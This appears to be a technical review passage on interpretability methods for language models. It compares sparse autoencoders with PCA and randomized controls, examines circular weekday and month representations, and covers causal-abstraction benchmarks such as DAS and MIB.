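PCA is the simplest baseline for an SAE. It uses the same directions for every activation, while an SAE picks a few for each one from a dictionary of thousands. An SAE can therefore easily reconstruct more with the same number of coefficients. Better reconstruction doesn't show that the SAE has found better units, because dictionaries made partly of random directions also score well on the usual tests. Researchers have also combined the two methods, using PCA on groups of SAE features to find a circle of weekdays inside language models. This circle is now the standard example of a feature that needs more than one direction.

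### Explained variance and recovered loss

Explained variance compares the reconstruction x̂ with the activation x itself:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where E is the average over activations. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation.

Recovered loss measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

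recovered loss = (L_zero − L_rec) / (L_zero − L_orig)

Here L_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, L_rec is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero.

Explained variance and loss recovered can disagree because the variance along a direction doesn't determine how much it affects the model's output. Suppose 30% of the variance lies along a direction that later layers don't use, and 1% lies along a direction that determines whether the model writes "is" or "are". A reconstruction that drops only the unused direction has an explained variance of 0.70 and recovers all of the loss, whereas one that drops only the verb direction has an explained variance of 0.99 but makes the model get verbs wrong.

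Real models have something close to an ignored direction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Cancedda on a small subspace that accounts for much of the residual stream's length but has little direct effect on the next-token scores. But in Gemma 2 2B, ablating a pair of SAE features in this subspace made the model's predictions more concentrated, mostly by changing how the activation was normalized.

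Recovered loss can also make large differences look small, as with the GPT-4 SAE earlier. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, report 99.6% for a TopK SAE on GPT-2 and 98.7% for their own design. If the normal loss were 3 and the loss after zeroing were 10, these scores would correspond to losses of 3.028 and 3.091, so their design would increase the loss by more than three times as much as the TopK SAE.

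### What counts as an equal budget

PCA with k components reconstructs every activation from the same k directions, and no other fixed set of k directions explains more variance. An SAE with k active features also uses k coefficients, but the set of active features can vary between activations, so it carries information that PCA's fixed set does not. There are about 2¹⁰⁹⁰ ways to choose 120 features from 24,576, so the choice can convey up to 1,090 bits, or about nine per active feature.

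PCA can't have a dictionary as large as a sparse autoencoder's, because it has at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions, and with all of them it reconstructs every activation perfectly. A useful comparison therefore has to give both the number of coefficients and the number of directions available.

Clustering describes each activation only by the group it belongs to. K-means, the usual method, sorts activations into groups and replaces each one with its group's average. This is like an SAE with exactly one active feature at a fixed strength. With 256 groups, the description contains at most 8 bits of information.

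Dalili and Mahdavi sorted 120,000 GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters and found 16 principal components within each cluster. They then reconstructed 30,000 new activations, using up to 16 of the 256 resulting subspaces for each one. This explained 84.0% of the variance, while ordinary PCA with 256 components explained 74.5%. Both methods used at most 256 dimensions per activation, but the clustering method chose from 4,096 directions, 16 times as many as PCA had, and its choice of subspaces could convey about 83 more bits. The result shows that different activations occupy different subspaces, which a single set of components can't exploit. Neither method was an SAE, and these figures don't measure how well GPT-2 would predict text with either reconstruction.

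A test on artificial data shows that an SAE can explain much more variance by choosing its directions, but that this gain may mean little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made 100-dimensional activations by adding together an average of 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200 random ones. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67.

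Korznikov and colleagues didn't test PCA, but its approximate score can be worked out from the setup. The 3,200 directions cover the space almost evenly, so 20 principal components would explain only about a quarter of the variance, and matching the SAEs would take about 60. Yet these SAEs found almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Only the TopK SAE recovered most of them, finding 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

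### Dictionaries with random parts

The true features of a real model are unknown, so an SAE's dictionary can't be compared with them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained SAEs that could learn only part of what an SAE normally learns, and checked whether the usual tests would detect the restriction. They used activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features.

The "frozen decoder" SAE kept its dictionary directions at their random starting values and learned only when to use them. The "frozen encoder" SAE kept its encoder weights at their random starting values and learned its thresholds and dictionary directions. In a "soft-frozen" SAE, each dictionary direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above.

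| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU, L0 = 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Readability (BatchTopK, L0 = 160) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one feature (BatchTopK, L0 = 225) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Targeted edits of facts (BatchTopK, several L0) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

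The readability score comes from a detection test like the one in the comparison of transcoders with SAEs. Random guessing would score 0.50 on this test and on concept detection. An example of editing a fact is changing the country that the model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city.

The near-perfect matches come mostly from the soft-frozen SAE, which is much less random than its name suggests because it can learn a great deal while staying close to where it started. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can turn by 37 degrees and reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature it needs to represent. By comparison, two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

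The fully frozen versions are better controls, and most of the tests separate them from a trained SAE. The exception is concept detection, where a frozen decoder scored as well as a trained one, and even random detection patterns scored only 0.05 lower. Among tens of thousands of features, some will follow almost any concept by chance, so a good score on this test is very weak evidence that the SAE has learned the right features.

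Another control randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs can find interpretable features in transformers with random weights. An untrained model's activations still depend on the tokens in the text, so a feature could be interpretable merely because it follows a word or a group of words. Interpretability alone therefore can't show that the language model learned a feature during training.

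### Different seeds and features that are almost always on

PCA normally has a unique solution, but the features an SAE learns depend on the random values its training starts from. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Korznikov and colleagues cite this and other work when they list sensitivity to starting values among the known problems of SAEs. This sensitivity makes it hard to call any one SAE's features the model's own set of units.

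Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds may be less serious than it looks. If a concept occupies a circle in a plane, three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reconstruct every point on it with at most two active at once, and so can three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets span the same plane, but no feature in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any feature in the other. Comparing the features one by one would therefore suggest that the two SAEs represent different things.

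This can't be the whole explanation, because three SAE designs also missed nearly all the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where each feature was a single direction and was active independently of the others. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would have to compare the subspaces spanned by groups of features as well as single directions.

Features that are active on many tokens recur more reliably. SAE features are supposed to be mostly off, but usually some are active on more than 10% of tokens, and sometimes on half. To test whether these dense features were accidents of training, Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse features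 didn't have this effect, so the dense features must reflect something in the activations.

Dense features often come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions. An SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so representing a quantity that can be positive or negative takes two features. PCA represents it with one signed coordinate. However, dense features match the principal components only to a limited extent. One opposed pair consistently aligned with the first principal component, with a cosine above 0.75, but the other dense features mostly did not lie in the span of the top five.

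Some of the other dense features tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, promoted next tokens that begin with a certain letter, or helped regulate the model's confidence in its predictions. Sun and colleagues could account for less than half of the dense features. They also warn that two dense features that are usually active together may span the right subspace without lining up with the quantities the model represents in it.

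### From clusters of features to a circle of days

The days of the week are the best-known case in which a single direction seems too small a unit. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need two or more dimensions and can't be split into simpler ones. A two-dimensional representation doesn't qualify if some choice of axes makes its coordinates independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or if it combines features that never occur together, such as separate directions for different breeds of dog. A circle qualifies because its two coordinates depend on each other and neither is zero most of the time.

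Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find candidate planes. If a concept occupies a plane, an SAE is likely to cover it with many features that point in similar directions. They therefore grouped the features by cosine similarity and reconstructed each activation from one group at a time. They then applied PCA to these partial reconstructions and looked at pairs of neighboring components.

In GPT-2 small, the second and third principal components of one group of features showed the seven days in a circle, in calendar order. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, so the whole structure was closer to a cone than a flat circle. Other groups gave circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Among 1,000 groups ranked by an automatic score for how hard they were to split, those for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. Mistral 7B, a larger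 open model, also had circles of days and months.

Finding the weekday circle took both PCA and the SAE. PCA on all the activations would have ranked directions by their variance across every kind of text, so the weekday plane would not have ranked near the top. The SAE isolated a group of features related to days, but no single feature showed the circle.

### Testing the circle on calendar arithmetic

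A circle suits calendar arithmetic because counting two days forward from Saturday wraps around to Monday. Engels and colleagues tested language models on this arithmetic with prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 combinations correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly, although its representations of the days form a circle.

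The researchers numbered the days from 0 to 6 and assigned day a the point

c(a) = (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

They reduced the activation h on the day's token to its first five principal components, Wh, and learned a matrix P that minimized the average of ‖PWh − c(a)‖². Learning P required labels, but finding the SAE clusters did not. To change Monday to Thursday, they set the two circular coordinates to Thursday's point and replaced the rest of the activation, which could still have encoded Monday, with its average over all the prompts.

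In the early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the target day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. Another experiment in Mistral moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. The angle mostly determined which answer the model preferred, as one would expect if the angle represents the day.

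Intervening on the plane found by the SAE also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it put the target answer ahead of the original one by an average of 2.01 logits, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted directly to the activations. When both layer-8 planes were used at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave the target a lead of 2.32 logits, while the fitted plane gave it almost no lead. This suggests that the fitted plane partly reflected details specific to layer 8.

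These interventions show that the model can use the plane to identify which day the prompt is about, but not that it finds the answer by moving around the circle. Any plane that separates the seven days could supply the same information to a quite different calculation.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such a calculation in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The circle of months is present on the token "August", but the addition happens at the last token of the prompt, around layer 18. The researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25.

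The evidence comes from experiments that used DAS to find the subspaces holding the result in each task, then swapped results between tasks. Inserting the result of "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Inserting the result of a months question into an addition prompt made the model write the sum. For months questions the model had answered wrong, such as twenty months after October, this second intervention produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

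The model does use circles in this addition, but their periods are those of ordinary decimal numbers. It represents 14 partly by its position in cycles of 2, 5 and 10, rather than in the cycle of 12 months or 7 days. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 MLP neurons in layer 18 that compute these positions for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. Changing the positions alone could redirect the answer only when the researchers made them ten times as strong as usual, so the model probably uses other information as well.

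This is good evidence that multi-dimensional features matter and that the most visible circle need not be the one the model uses to compute the answer. It doesn't establish how Mistral 7B does calendar arithmetic, since Feucht and colleagues studied a different model.

### Seven states or a continuous circle

Engels and colleagues also asked whether the space between two days on the circle means anything. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it toward Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

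Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced this shift in Llama 3.1 8B but interpreted it differently. Clock times caused a shift of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation due to clock time lay outside the weekday plane. In these prompts, which varied both the hour and the day, the first principal component followed the hour, and the circle of days lay in the second and third.

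They then gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the hour it predicted. Moving the activation halfway to the next day on the circle changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along the part of the early-late direction outside the circle moved it by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other. The model therefore has a direction for the time of day that affects its predictions and is different from the position between two days on the circle.

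The gaps between days on the circle also stayed empty when the prompt left the day uncertain. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed near the line from the center of the circle to one of the two days, and moved toward the center as the day became less certain. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven separate clusters remained.

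Moving the activation at layer 2 around the circle at constant speed also changed the model's behavior unevenly, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. The change was smoother at layer 28, close to the output. The researchers interpret the layer 2 result as a sign of seven separate states, but part of the effect came from the seven weekday tokens in the output. Weekdays are also separate by definition, so a continuous concept such as color or temperature might behave differently.

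### Why a circle splits into many features

A dictionary that can use only one feature at a time can perfectly reconstruct only the points along its directions. With N directions spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the point on the circle halfway between two neighbors has an error of sin(180°/N). Seven directions leave an error of up to 0.43, and reducing the maximum error to 0.1 takes 32 directions. Halving the error takes about twice as many directions.

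Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. If a feature occupies a subspace of d dimensions and the dictionary may use only k < d directions for it, then reconstructing it to within an error ε takes at least

C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

directions, where t is the length of the feature's vector and C is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. The result assumes that the feature takes every value within some region of its subspace. For a circle with one active direction, the exponent is 1. For a feature with six dimensions, it is 5, so reducing the error tenfold multiplies this minimum by 100,000. The growth disappears once k equals d.

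An L1 penalty encourages feature splitting even if two directions can be active together. Take the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which can represent every point in a plane if their coefficients can be negative. For the point (0.71, 0.71), let the loss be half the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The best coefficients are 0.61 for each direction, which gives a loss of about 0.131. Adding a third direction that points at the target reduces the loss to 0.095. The dictionary still spans the same plane, but one coefficient replaces two. Dalili and Mahdavi show that any new direction in the plane lowers the average loss when the points cover the whole circle. Their proof applies to L1 penalties and doesn't show that TopK SAEs must split features.

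For weekdays, however, it matters whether the model represents values between the days. If it has only seven states, seven features can reconstruct them exactly, one at a time. A dictionary with one feature for each day would then be a reasonable description, though it would leave out the calendar order. The case for a unit larger than a single feature is stronger where intermediate values occur.

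Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways a dictionary can represent a curved structure. It can capture the structure with a few features that are always active together, or tile it with features for separate regions. Trained SAEs often do neither neatly. On artificial data, SAEs captured the structures best when the number of active features was close to the true number. With more active features, several redundant features fired at each point, and each feature became less specific. SAEs trained on language models also showed a mixture of tiling and redundancy.

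This makes it hard to tell which features belong to the same structure. Features for opposite sides of a circle point in different directions, so grouping by cosine similarity may separate them. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to which features tend to fire together and which tend not to. Features that cover different parts of the same structure should rarely fire together, because an activation is usually in only one place on it. On the artificial data, the resulting groups matched the true structures.

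### Dictionaries made of subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi's own design, SASA, is meant to prevent splitting by making each unit a small subspace. The version for GPT-2 had 4,096 groups of six directions each. For each activation, it kept the 20 groups with the strongest response and set the others to zero. Within an active group, all six coefficients could vary without a sparsity penalty. A separate penalty reduced the number of dimensions a group used when fewer than six were enough.

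SASA recovered 98.7% of the loss, while ordinary SAEs with the same total of 24,576 directions and 120 active coefficients recovered at least 99.6%. SASA has fewer possible combinations to choose from, because it picks 20 groups from 4,096 rather than 120 separate features. Its choice can convey only about 180 bits, compared with about 1,090 for an ordinary SAE, which may explain part of its poorer reconstruction.

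SASA kept related concepts together better than ordinary SAEs did. On ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colors, the rate of feature absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one, was 23.9% for SASA and 46.4% for the best ordinary SAE. The SASA group that best detected a family also identified which member was present 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for up to six features from the best ordinary SAE. This comparison probably favors groups, because the researchers chose the SAE features by how well they detected the whole family. A feature that fired only on "Tuesday" would rank poorly even though it identifies that day perfectly. Automatic descriptions were less accurate for SASA groups, at 83.2% compared with 86.3% to 88.4%, perhaps because one sentence can't easily describe everything a group represents.

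They also trained SASA on Mistral 7B and found a group in which the months formed a complete circle. Removing the subspace of the group that best detected months reduced the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9% on prompts that called for one, while removing control groups left it at 84.7% or higher. The model therefore depends on this subspace to name a month. The test counted all the month names together, so it doesn't show whether the model uses their order around the circle.

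## Finding named variables: learned causal subspaces against SAEs, PCA and neurons

Removing the month subspace from Mistral 7B showed that the model depends on it to name a month, but it didn't show how the subspace distinguishes June from July. To test whether part of an activation holds a quantity, a researcher has to change its value and check whether the output changes as predicted. Causal abstraction is a framework for stating and checking such predictions, and since 2024 researchers have used it to compare feature bases. Directions trained for a named variable have done best in these comparisons, while SAE features have mostly done no better than the activation's individual coordinates. More recent work shows that a method can pass this kind of test with directions that the model hardly uses.

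### A carry digit as a causal variable

To add 17 and 25 on paper, we add 7 and 5, write down 2, carry 1, and then add 1, 1 and 2 to get 4. A causal model of this procedure has a variable for each digit of the two numbers, for the carry, and for each digit of the answer, with rules for computing the carry and the answer's digits from the variables before them. Intervening on a variable means fixing its value and recomputing everything that depends on it. If we fix the carry at 0, the procedure gives 32 instead of 42.

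*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether some part of a language model's activation, at a certain layer and token, affects the model's answer in the same way that the carry affects the procedure's answer. Suppose the base input is "17+25=" and the counterfactual input is "30+47=", which has no carry. Giving the procedure the counterfactual's carry changes its answer from 42 to 32. If part of the activation plays the same role, copying that part from the model's run on "30+47=" into its run on "17+25=" should also produce 32. The model would instead write 77 if that part held the whole answer, or 42 if it had no effect.

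When the two agree on every such intervention, the causal model is an abstraction of the language model. It leaves out most of what the language model does, such as how it reads the digits, but it must correctly predict what changes when the carry changes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes that this kind of agreement is what it means for any physical system, including a brain, to carry out a computation.

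Agreement is rarely perfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of input pairs on which the language model's output after the swap matches the causal model's. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which pairs were used, because if half of them require no change in the output, an intervention that does nothing scores 50%.

### Learning the directions

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds the relevant part of an activation by training. The researcher chooses a variable, a layer, a token position and a number of directions k. DAS starts with k random directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another. With these directions as the columns of a matrix R, the projection P in the interchange intervention is RRᵀ, which gives

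h = b + RRᵀ(c − b)

where b and c are the activations on the base and counterfactual inputs. Rᵀ(c − b) measures how far the two activations differ along each direction, and multiplying by R turns these differences back into a change in the activation.

For each training pair, DAS replaces b with h and runs the remaining layers. The causal model supplies the correct answer, and the loss is the negative log probability that the language model assigns to it. A backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to R, and the directions then rotate slightly to reduce the loss while staying at right angles to each other. The language model's weights stay fixed. After many steps, the researcher measures IIA on new pairs.

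Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The language model adds a carry whenever 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ is above 3, and it reads the tens digits from the perpendicular combination, −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂. Let b = (2, 1) and c = (0, 5). The carry combination is 2 for b and 4 for c, so only the counterfactual has a carry. The tens combination is −1 for b and 3 for c. With R = (0.6, 0.8),

Rᵀ(c − b) = 0.6 × (−2) + 0.8 × 4 = 2

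h = (2, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.6)

The carry combination is now 4, as in the counterfactual, and the tens combination is still −1, as in the base.

Copying either coordinate alone would not do this. Copying only h₁ gives (0, 1), whose carry combination is 0.8, so there is no carry. Copying only h₂ gives (2, 5), which adds the carry but also changes the tens digits by moving their combination from −1 to 1.4. If DAS started at either of these directions, the wrong answers would produce a high loss, and training would turn R toward (0.6, 0.8).

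### Selecting existing units with a mask

Neurons, principal components and SAE features already have directions, so the researcher only has to select some of them. There are too many subsets to try one by one. The usual solution is a learned mask, which gives each unit i a trainable number mᵢ and mixes the unit's values on the two inputs:

fᵢ = (1 − σ(mᵢ/T)) fᵢ(b) + σ(mᵢ/T) fᵢ(c)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which lies between 0 and 1, and T is a temperature that falls during training. A unit with m = 0.5 takes 62% of its value from the counterfactual when T = 1 and practically all of it when T = 0.01. With m = −0.5, the share falls from 38% to almost nothing. By the end of training, nearly every unit takes its value entirely from one input or the other. Training the mask uses the same pairs and loss as DAS.

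The "neurons" in these comparisons are residual stream coordinates, not the hidden MLP neurons that gave small circuits for subject-verb agreement.

For SAEs, Mueller and colleagues keep the base input's reconstruction error in the activation. If S is the set of selected features, this gives

h = b + Σ_{i∈S} (fᵢ(c) − fᵢ(b)) dᵢ

As in the ablation experiments, a poor reconstruction then does no damage by itself. But even selecting every SAE feature does not copy the part of c that the SAE fails to reconstruct, whereas selecting every neuron copies c exactly.

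### Countries and continents in GPT-2 small

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) is an early comparison that uses RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues that tests whether a method can separate several facts about the same thing. GPT-2 small completes "Toronto is a city in the country of" with "Canada". If a set of features holds the country and nothing else, copying those features from a run on Tokyo should change this answer to "Japan", but the model should still answer "North America" when the prompt asks for Toronto's continent. The score is the average accuracy on the two kinds of prompt.

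Even with five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 small gave both facts correctly for only 40 cities with single-token names. Pairing these cities gave 1,600 interventions for each attribute. Chaudhary and Geiger tested a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a standard SAE by Joseph Bloom, and two SAEs by Braun and colleagues trained to preserve GPT-2's predictions. One of those two was also trained to preserve the activations of later layers. The table gives scores in percent for changing one attribute while keeping the other.

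| Units | Country, layer 1 | Continent, layer 1 | Country, layer 5 | Continent, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Braun SAE, predictions | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Braun SAE, predictions and later layers | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

The OpenAI SAE and the neurons look about equally good, but neither really separated country from continent. To change the country at layer 1, the mask copied 89% of the neurons. This gave the right country 96% of the time but the right continent only 46%, because the continent usually changed too. To change the continent, the mask copied only 12% of the neurons, which kept the country on 97% of prompts but gave the right continent on only 48%. The OpenAI SAE failed in the same way, with one accuracy of at least 95% and the other near 50%.

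Some of the other SAEs also lost much of the information. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced GPT-2's layer 1 activation with an SAE's reconstruction of it, without swapping anything, the model kept 95% of its knowledge of the cities with the OpenAI SAE but only about half with Bloom's.

The DAS result shows that linear directions can separate these facts, so an SAE could in principle have found them too. However, the random split was by pair rather than by city, so the test pairs mostly recombined cities that DAS had seen in training. At layer 1, DAS also copied 76% of its directions to change the country. With so many directions and only 40 cities, some of its success may be specific to those cities.

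### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) extended this comparison to more tasks and models. One part ranks methods for finding circuits and doesn't compare feature bases. The other tests how well a method can locate a named variable. This second part uses Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, and includes only examples that the language model answers correctly.

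Two of the tasks are multiple-choice questions. One set asks for the color of an object described in the prompt, and the other, ARC (Easy), consists of school science questions. The causal model for both finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position, so it has a position variable and an answer variable. Changing the letters can distinguish the two variables. Suppose the base question has options A to D with the fourth correct, and the counterfactual has options Q to T with the second correct. Copying the position from the counterfactual should make the language model answer "B", while copying the answer should make it write "R".

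The benchmark also includes two-digit addition, with the carry as its variable, and a version of RAVEL, with the continent, country and language of a city as its variables. In RAVEL, half of the base prompts are about the attribute the intervention targets. The other half are about a different attribute, so their answers should stay the same. An intervention that does nothing therefore scores about 50%.

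For these tasks, Mueller and colleagues intervened on the residual stream at a few chosen tokens. The SAEs came from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. DAS used 16 directions for the position and carry variables, an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions for the city attributes, and half of the dimensions for the answer. The table gives IIA in percent for the best token at each layer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. "Whole" means copying the entire activation.

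| Task and variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC: answer | Gemma 2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| ARC: answer | Llama 3.1 | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| ARC: position | Gemma 2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| ARC: position | Llama 3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
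| Colors: answer | Gemma 2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Colors: answer | Llama 3.1 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Colors: position | Gemma 2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Colors: position | Llama 3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| City: continent | Gemma 2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
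| City: continent | Llama 3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City: country | Gemma 2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| City: country | Llama 3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City: language | Gemma 2 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| City: language | Llama 3.1 | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
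| Addition: carry | Gemma 2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Addition: carry | Llama 3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every row except the carry in Gemma 2, where no method worked. SAE features score lower on average than neurons in all 16 rows. The gap reaches 14 points on the multiple-choice tasks but is 1 to 4 points on the city attributes.

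PCA does better than SAEs on all four ARC rows, but SAEs do better on every city attribute and on three of the four rows for color questions. Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA scored lower on the color questions because its components were computed from only about 100 examples. A shortage of data can't explain PCA's lower scores on the city attributes, which had plenty of examples, although the SAE's lead there is only 1 to 3 points. On the country of a city, both methods score about as well as an intervention that does nothing.

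Scores at the best layer can be misleading. Copying the whole activation at the last layer and last token always transfers the answer, because that activation alone determines what the model writes next. The perfect scores in the last column therefore don't show whether a method can isolate the answer. DAS scores lower on Gemma 2 partly because it can copy only half the dimensions. Averaging over layers is a better test, but it also counts layers where the variable may not be present at the chosen tokens.

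For GPT-2 small, the benchmark uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary". Its causal model has one variable for the position of the repeated name and one for the name itself, and predicts how strongly GPT-2 prefers one name over the other. Mueller and colleagues intervened on the outputs of four attention heads and measured the squared error of this prediction, so lower is better. They did not include SAEs in this test. For the position, the errors were 2.20 for DAS, 2.22 for neurons, 2.24 for PCA and 2.45 for copying whole heads. For the name, they were 2.08, 2.35, 2.33 and 2.82, in the same order.

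### The missing carry

Half of the addition pairs are random and half differ mainly in the carry, so an intervention that does nothing would be right about 25% of the time. Every method averaged only slightly more than that on Gemma 2, which splits numbers into single digits. DAS averaged 54% on Llama 3.1, which has single tokens for multi-digit numbers.

Even this result is weaker than it looks, because an intervention that copies a finished answer passes the test as well as one that copies a carry. For example, with 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the counterfactual, the causal model predicts 82 after the swap, which is what 17 + 75 would come to without its carry. But 82 is also the answer to 11 + 71. Mueller and colleagues found that interventions at the last token worked from the middle layers onward on pairs like this one and failed completely on random pairs. They concluded that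 the interventions had probably moved the tens digit of the answer.

Llama 3.1 8B may not use a carry at all. The work on calendar arithmetic found that this model represents a sum partly by its position in cycles of 2, 5 and 10, which is quite unlike addition on paper. Mueller and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model represents a carry, but not along any fixed set of directions, in which case finding it would take a non-linear method.

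### How even the comparison is

DAS has an advantage because it can rotate its directions to fit the variable, while the masks can only select from directions that PCA or an SAE fixed without any information about it. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper reference point for the unsupervised methods. However, a researcher has to train DAS again for every variable and layer. The benchmark scores also don't reflect an SAE's ability to reveal variables that nobody had named.

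The comparison between SAE features and neurons is more even, since both get the same masks, pairs and loss. SAE features never average higher than neurons, which is a poor result given that neurons need no training of their own. The test may put SAEs at a disadvantage, because the mask has to select from many more SAE features than neurons, sometimes with very few examples, and because no choice of features can transfer the counterfactual's reconstruction error. The published scores don't show how much of the gap this explains. PCA has an advantage over SAEs on tasks with enough data, because its components are computed from the task's own activations, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text.

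IIA also doesn't measure how many units the intervention copies or whether anyone can interpret them. A mask that selects a thousand neurons, or a DAS subspace with half the dimensions of the residual stream, may get a high score but explain little. A slightly lower score from ten interpretable SAE features could be more useful. The benchmark shows that SAEs are not a good way to isolate these particular variables, but it doesn't show that their features explain nothing.

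### Non-linear maps and the risk of fitting anything

The first attempts to beat DAS on this benchmark came from a public competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the part on named variables, submitting two versions of DAS with a non-linear step. One passes the features through a tanh function, which maps every number to between −1 and 1, and the other adds a small MLP during training.

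On Llama 3.1, the tanh version raised the average score from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country and from 63% to 72% for its language. The MLP version did about as well. On the color questions, the gains over DAS were at most 4 points. On the carry variable, the tanh version scored 53%, compared with 54% for DAS, so this non-linear step didn't reveal a hidden carry.

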